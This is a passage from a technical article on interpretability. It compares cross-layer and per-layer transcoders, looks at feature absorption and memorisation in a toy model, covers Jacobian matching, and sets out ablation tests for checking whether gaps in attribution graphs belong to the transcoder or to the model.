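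The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes "sell", and another that fires on the commas in this particular list. But these connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or fire on almost anything. The researchers found no counterpart in it to the present-tense supernode. From this graph alone, an analyst would conclude that the model had memorised the whole passage and used no grammar.

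To test whether the present-tense latents were real, the researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The latents fired in the expected place on 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and on none of the controls. Reversing the latents at moderate strength (−0.7 times) changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling". They were also active on an invented licence with a similar list, where the same intervention produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

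The interventions are the strongest part of this evidence because they changed the output of the language model itself, on text it could not have memorised. They show that the model has a direction that controls verb form, but not how much the model relies on it when reciting the licence. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right about this passage and the per-layer transcoder wrong. The present-tense latents also missed nine of the 20 lists, so they may have gaps too.

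The researchers argue that calling this ordinary absorption, in which a licence latent takes over the role of a more general grammar latent, would be defensible only if the grammar latents fired solely on memorised licences, but they fire on other text too. Either way, the graph has no node for a general part of the computation.

### Objections to the study

Readers of the study's online version disputed how much it proves. One commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and suggested giving the toy model inputs other than +1 and −1. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original model has e = 2 and the other three values at 0, so its answer is i = 1. A per-layer transcoder that copied the neurons would also give 1, but a lookup table made of four latents like the one above gives 0.

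Lange, who co-wrote the study, agreed that a faithful replacement should also match the model on other data, but considers faithfulness the stronger requirement. For example, two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. A description of how one does it would still be wrong about the other.

For circuit tracing, the two positions are closer than they seem, because analysts use graphs to predict what will happen when they intervene inside a model, and erasing an intermediate value gives the later layers an unusual input. In the toy model, the CLT incorrectly predicts the effect of that erasure, even on the 16 inputs it was trained on.

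Another commenter suspected that a faithful one-layer CLT was possible for this task, and thought the licence case might show only that one CLT had missed one latent. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, so a one-step account can't be faithful even with perfect reconstruction, and that the training loss makes such omissions likely in general. The toy model supports the claim about the loss, but one licence example and two layer comparisons are too few to establish how often CLTs skip steps in language models. Lange also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest to represent as a lookup table.

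The study's preferred remedy, which the researchers had not tested, is to add up the decoder norms layer by layer instead of taking the norm of the joined vector. Hansen had tried something similar while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how L0 was spread across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder norms, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The tanh may explain why the spread of L0 changed so little, since it restores the incentive even when the norms are added separately. This informal test of one penalty doesn't refute the study's explanation, but it suggests that changing the norm alone won't solve the problem.

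The researchers also propose limiting how far a latent can write. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390. The transcoder could still skip steps within those five layers, but a latent could no longer jump from the first layer to the last.

### The case for cross-layer transcoders

CLTs have advantages over per-layer transcoders. On the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched the model's most likely next token more often than per-layer transcoders did. In a pair of example graphs for one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In another pair, the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, though completeness was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

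Much of the shortening comes from merging repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The CLT replaced them with latents at layer 1. If the model is only strengthening one signal from layer to layer, merging the steps loses nothing and leaves the analyst much less to read.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that the CLT may also skip a step on the same prompt. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If this also happens in the original model, the CLT has hidden part of the mechanism.

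Path length and replacement score aren't enough to choose between the two types of transcoder, because skipping a step can improve both measures, and so can absorption. The CLTs' closer match to the model's output is better evidence that they capture useful structure, but a lookup table can also match outputs.

In their five-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues found a smaller advantage for CLTs. They trained both types on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, giving the per-layer transcoders about 131,000 latents per layer and the CLTs 33,000. On 260 prompts, CLTs generally had better replacement scores at a given sparsity, but the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. The review leaves open why cross-layer connections help and what they correspond to in the model.

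A CLT is a reasonable choice for finding the main inputs and outputs of a circuit. But a CLT graph is not enough by itself to support a claim about the steps in between, such as whether a model calculates an answer or recalls it.

### Tracing with both types and ablating the middle

The circuit-tracer library runs both types of transcoder, and Gemma 2 2B has open versions of each, so an analyst can check a suspicious shortcut without training anything.

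1. **Trace the same prompt with both.** Look for an intermediate concept that has a node in the per-layer graph and none in the CLT graph. Match nodes by the texts on which they fire and the words they promote, since the index numbers have no relation to each other.

2. **Find out where the CLT put the missing work.** Both dictionaries predict the same MLP outputs, so their decoder vectors for a layer are comparable. If the per-layer graph has a latent $j$ at layer $m$ whose decoder direction, scaled to length one, is $\hat{d}_j$, the contribution of earlier CLT latents along that direction is

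$$\sum_{\ell < m} \sum_i a_i^{\ell}\; d_i^{\,\ell \to m} \cdot \hat{d}_j$$

Suppose latent $j$ contributes 4.0. If earlier CLT latents supply 3.8 of it, the CLT computes the step in an earlier layer. If all the CLT's latents together supply almost nothing, the missing part is in the error node, and the CLT has failed to learn the step. Nobody has tested this derivation on real graphs.

3. **Ablate the suspected middle step in the original model.** Moving work to an earlier layer is harmless if the layers only repeat one signal, so the analyst has to find out whether the later layer needs the intermediate result. Ablating the middle layer's contribution everywhere is a quick first test, but it also removes any direct effect on the output. The more precise test removes the contribution only from what the later MLP layer reads.

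For the Copenhagen prompt, the analyst would remove only the Copenhagen direction from the input of the layer that appears to write "Denmark". If the layer stops writing "Denmark", it depends on the Copenhagen signal, and a CLT graph in which the earliest latents supply "Denmark" has skipped a step. If the layer still writes "Denmark", it may be using another source, or the removal may have been incomplete.

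The study recommends this kind of test because it separates two cases that look alike in a CLT graph. After the analyst breaks the connection between layers, layers that independently write the same direction still write it, but a later layer that transforms an earlier layer's result does not. The study also suggests a simpler warning sign, a layer whose neurons are clearly active although the CLT has almost no active latents there.

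When the ablation confirms the intermediate step, the analyst should take that part of the circuit from the per-layer graph, even if its scores are lower.

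## Deciding whether a gap belongs to the transcoder or to the model

When a general latent stays off on one word, the gap may accurately reflect the model. Suppose a model works out the first letter of most words from their spelling but has memorised the letter for "short". A "starts with S" latent that stays off on "short" then matches what the MLP layer does. If the model instead applies the same rule to "short" as to every other S word, the gap exists only in the transcoder. Both cases can produce the same attribution graph, so the analyst has to examine the original model to tell them apart.

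*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains why this matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what a model represents. If its latents are interpretable and add up to the activation, they validly describe what the activation contains, even if they make the computation hard to follow. A transcoder replaces a step of the computation. Its latents can all be interpretable and reproduce the layer's output accurately but compute it by a different mechanism, which may give different results on unusual inputs.

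A per-layer transcoder has to match the model's state after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, where two programs whose memory has to match after every step are probably running the same algorithm. But the mechanisms can still differ within a single layer.

### A transcoder that memorised an input

Olah demonstrated this with a one-layer model that computes absolute values:

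$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The model has two neurons for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values. In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained with a tanh sparsity penalty recovered the model's neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a latent that fires on $p$ and writes $p$:

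$$y \mathrel{+}= p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are a weight and a threshold that the transcoder learns. The latents for the first three coordinates were still there, but their encoder vectors had rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. The original function doesn't treat $p$ differently from any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not. As in absorption, a latent for a specific case had taken over the work of general ones and left them with gaps.

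Memorisation requires both repetition and pressure for sparsity. The general solution needs three active latents on $p$, while the memorised one needs only one. Without a sparsity penalty, using fewer latents doesn't lower the loss, because the general solution is already exact. Without repetition, $p$ almost never appears in training, so a latent reserved for it barely lowers the loss. Olah varied both and found that memorisation depended on the product of penalty strength and frequency. The same product appears in the earlier formula for the degree of absorption under an imperfect hierarchy.

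The general latents can rotate away from $p$. Suppose, for example, that the encoder vector for the first coordinate changes from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and the encoder vectors for the other two coordinates change in the same way. All three latents now have a preactivation of 0 on $p$, but each still works correctly when its own coordinate is the only nonzero one. The rotation causes errors on other inputs. On $(0, -1, 0)$, for example, the first latent now fires at 0.5 although its own coordinate is zero.

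To measure memorisation, Olah took the contribution $c_i(p)$ of each latent to the output on $p$ and calculated

$$m_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(c_i(p) \cdot \hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j \leq 3}\; c_i(p) \cdot e_j\Big)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length one and $e_j$ is the direction of coordinate $j$. A general latent that writes one unit to the first coordinate gets $0.58 - 1$, which the ReLU turns into 0. The latent that writes $p$ gets $1.73 - 1 = 0.73$. The total for the transcoder is the sum over its latents. Olah calls the measure crude, but it separates the two solutions.

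### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms give the same output on $p$ but respond differently to small changes in the input. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for the effect of each input coordinate on each output coordinate. For the first three coordinates at $p$, with $\lambda = 1$, the Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

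In the original model, raising the first input raises only the first output. In the transcoder, it raises all three.

Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two matrices, a method called Jacobian matching:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

In this example the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Calculating it in full would be extremely expensive for a language model. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, so the Jacobian of one layer has about 5.3 million entries for every token. Olah instead uses an estimate that has the same value on average:

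$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert_2^2$$

Here $v$ is a random vector and $K$ is a constant. Standard training software can efficiently compute how a layer responds to one direction without building the whole matrix. If each entry of $v$ in the example is randomly 1 or −1, two of the eight possible vectors give 12 and the other six give 4. With $K = 1$, the average is 6, which is the correct value.

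Adding this penalty removed the memorised latent, though the general latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. Olah notes that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but very negative biases, so that they affect the Jacobian while barely firing. A tanh sparsity penalty discourages this more than an L1 penalty does. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that an analyst would rather leave out. Olah describes the results as preliminary and reports no test on a language model.

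Transcoders for language models do show the mismatch that the penalty targets. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared Jacobians on Anthropic's 18-layer research model and found that the match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. An analyst therefore can't assume that a larger transcoder with a lower error follows the model's steps more closely. Part of the problem is structural. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum over active latents of the decoder vector times the encoder vector,

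$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\,:\,z_i > 0} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

so with 50 active latents it can respond to at most 50 independent directions. Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing latents with matrices that switch on and off, each of which can respond to many directions at once. These matched the original Jacobian substantially better at the same L0. However, attribution graphs that include them are more unwieldy, and some of the matrices have no clear interpretation.

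### Testing a gap on the original layer

An analyst using released transcoders can't change how they were trained, but can run the original MLP layer on altered inputs and compare its output with the transcoder's. Let $u_1$ be the direction in the layer's input that represents an initial S, and $u_2$ the direction that represents the word "short". In the simple transcoder model with full absorption, the general latent's encoder is $u_1 - u_2$ and the "short" latent's encoder is $u_2$.

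A useful first step is to remove only the first-letter component from the "short" latent's output. Chanin and colleagues did this with an SAE and found that the model relied on that component. But this test can't show whether the gap comes from the transcoder or the model, because a memorised fact about "short" would pass through the same latent. If the model's answer doesn't change, the gap doesn't matter for this prompt, perhaps because other layers supply the letter.

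To separate the two explanations, the analyst has to change the layer's input. One option is to halve the $u_1$ component at the token "short" and leave the rest of the input alone. The transcoder's output stays the same, because the general latent is already off and the "short" latent doesn't read $u_1$. Another option is to add the $u_2$ component to the input for "table", a combination that never occurs in text. The "short" latent then fires and writes an initial S for a word that begins with T.

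The table gives the first-letter output for each test, measured along the direction for S. The numbers are invented and follow from the simple model.

| Change to the layer's input | Transcoder | Original layer, if it applies the general rule | Original layer, if it has memorised "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Halve $u_1$ on "short" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Remove $u_2$ on "short" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
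| Add $u_2$ on "table" | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

If the layer gives 1.0 and 0.0, the gap belongs to the transcoder. The analyst should move the first-letter part of the "short" node's edges to the general latent and describe the circuit as a general rule. If the layer gives 2.0 both times, the transcoder is right and the graph should stay as it is, with "short" as a memorised exception. A result of 1.5 in the first test would mean the layer uses both mechanisms, with half of the contribution depending on the general rule.

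Removing the word's identity doesn't help show whether the gap belongs to the transcoder or to the model. Without $u_2$, the transcoder's general latent activates, and the layer uses its general rule whether or not it had memorised "short".

The tests depend on having the right directions. A probe for initial S on the layer's input estimates $u_1$, and the difference between the average input for "short" and for other S words estimates $u_2$. A word such as "storm", on which the general latent fires, is a good control. Halving $u_1$ there should reduce the output of both the transcoder and the layer to about 1.0. If the layer doesn't respond on "storm" either, the probe has probably found a direction that the layer doesn't use, and its result for "short" is uninformative.

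Unusual text is easier to try than altered activations, but the results are harder to interpret. The analyst is looking for an error like the one in Olah's toy model. With the rotated encoders above, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the transcoder is exact on $p$ but turns the rare input $(1, 1, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$. In a language model, misspellings or strange combinations of topics might expose a similar error. But transcoders also reconstruct unusual text badly for other reasons, as the scrambled malware request showed, so a large error alone is weak evidence of absorption.

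### How far to trust perturbation results

Researchers usually validate an attribution graph by changing latents rather than the input to a layer, which can't detect absorption. In constrained patching, Ameisen and colleagues change a latent's activation, compute the resulting MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold the outputs at those values, and run the later layers. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is linear, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm that effect and really tests only the effects further along the circuit.

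If an analyst suppresses the "short" latent, "say S" weakens and the graph's edge looks correct. This would happen whether the layer had memorised the word or the transcoder had absorbed the general rule. Perturbing an earlier latent that feeds the general feature, such as the one for "sh-", is more informative because the original layer then responds to a changed input.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well graphs predict such effects. On 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and recorded the change in later latents. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This supports using graphs to decide which latents matter, but the comparison covers only latents in the graph, so it omits any general latent that absorption has kept from activating.

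The test of mechanistic faithfulness perturbed the models in three ways, using a latent's encoder direction, a random direction, or a change to an earlier latent. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two models' responses was generally between 0.6 and 0.8. Where it was around 0.8, the normalised squared error was about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36, so most of this error comes from the direction of the change and little from its size.

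Both get worse over more layers, and the size of the change can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed, while the original model recalculates them. Larger CLTs showed signs of being slightly less faithful. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a lower error one layer later, but in the largest ones the errors grew slightly faster after that. An analyst testing a gap should therefore measure the output of the layer in question, or of one at most a few layers later, rather than rely on the final answer alone.

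Interventions in published case studies look more successful than these figures suggest, partly because they are coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a whole supernode, try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They then check whether the activation of other supernodes rises or falls, which is a much weaker test than predicting how far each latent should move.

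Their addition example shows how much detail such a check can miss. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should then have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly identified the part of the circuit that handles the last digit, but it was partly luck that the first answer was exactly 98.

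Supernodes can also hide absorption. If the analyst has merged "short" and "starts with S" into one supernode, suppressing it gives the same result whichever feature carries the first letter. The analyst has to separate the two features before testing the gap.

### Comparing latents with the layer's own neurons

The real units of an MLP layer are its neurons, so if a latent copies a neuron, the analyst can check whether the neuron has the same gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for such copies in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A neuron in these models multiplies two readings of the layer's input:

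$$a_i = \sigma\big(W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\,x\big)\,\big(W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\,x\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to the direction $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} + W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ if $a_i$ is positive and $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} - W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ if it is negative. The researchers therefore treated each neuron as two units. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same unit.

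Copies make up a small part of most dictionaries but fire often. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, they made up about 7% of the latents in one Gemma Scope 2 transcoder and 53% of the activations. In attribution graphs, they made up 56% to 61% of the latent nodes in the last third of the model. They were less common in early layers, where their share was at most 33% for any transcoder.

Copies also explain nearly all of the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Using only the copies gave the same figure, while using only the other latents gave about 0.05. In late layers, the model's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, even when limited to the same number of active units. The limit on the number of directions therefore can't be the only reason for the poor match.

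These results raise doubts about latents that match no neuron, but the evidence against them is mixed:

| Test | Evidence that they are artifacts | Evidence that some are real |
|---|---|---|
| Training again from a different random start | In a TopK transcoder with about 256,000 latents, 20,400 latents recurred, and 12,600 of those copied a neuron | In a JumpReLU transcoder of similar width, about 67,000 latents recurred, but only 13,000 latents copied a neuron |
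| Distance from the random start | In a TopK transcoder, their encoders kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values | In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of those still firing had moved far from the start |
| Meaning | Many have no clear counterpart in the layer | Some detect two-word phrases that no neuron detects cleanly |

The JumpReLU results matter here because the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders use JumpReLU. The researchers could not explain the tens of thousands of latents that recurred without matching a neuron.

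An experiment on addition is also hard to interpret. Earlier work had traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The researchers found 87 latents in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same part of the output, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched a neuron reduced it to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24, which were weaker matches, had no noticeable effect. The much larger drop from removing all 87 suggests that the 24 matter in combination with the others, although the researchers regard them as artifacts of training.

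A latent can also combine several neurons. On a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B were active, but none was specific to red, and one also fires on "transparent". A TopK transcoder had two latents that fired only on "red", and weighted sums of four neurons approximated their decoder vectors with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself treats "red" as a unit, but these latents at least separate a neuron's unrelated meanings.

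A poor match can also result from training that never found the layer's real units. *Sparse Transformer* gave a transcoder the same number of latents and the same sparsity as a layer whose units were known. The normalised error was 1%, but the average cosine similarity between the true output vectors and their closest matches was 0.709, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, even an ordinary MLP with the same design and width as the original recovered only 72.6% of the original's neurons, though it left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained. Low error is therefore poor evidence that a transcoder has found the layer's units.

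The study also states that feature absorption does not appear in its transcoders by default, but it reports no first-letter test to support this. It uses "absorption" to mean how often a latent's closest neuron is active when the latent fires, which is a different measure and was about 64% for a standard TopK transcoder. More relevantly, latents that copied a neuron typically fired only about a third as often as the neuron. Absorption could cause this, but so could a high threshold, competition for TopK slots, or a latent that represents just one of the neuron's meanings.

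The analyst can test a gap by first checking whether the general latent copies a neuron. If the matching neuron fires on "short" as strongly as on other S words and contributes the same first-letter information, the layer doesn't treat "short" as an exception and the gap belongs to the transcoder. If the neuron doesn't fire on "short" either, the layer may handle the word differently, although another group of neurons could be applying the same rule. The analyst can then add up the first-letter contributions of all the neurons on "short" and on "storm" to see whether the same neurons are responsible for both.

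This works best in late layers. A spelling feature such as "starts with S" is likely to appear early, where few latents copy neurons, so the analyst will more often have to alter the layer's input. Training a second transcoder from a different random initialization can also help. If the gap disappears, it probably came from the first transcoder. A gap that remains could still come from either the transcoder or the model, because the same pressure for sparsity acts on both transcoders.
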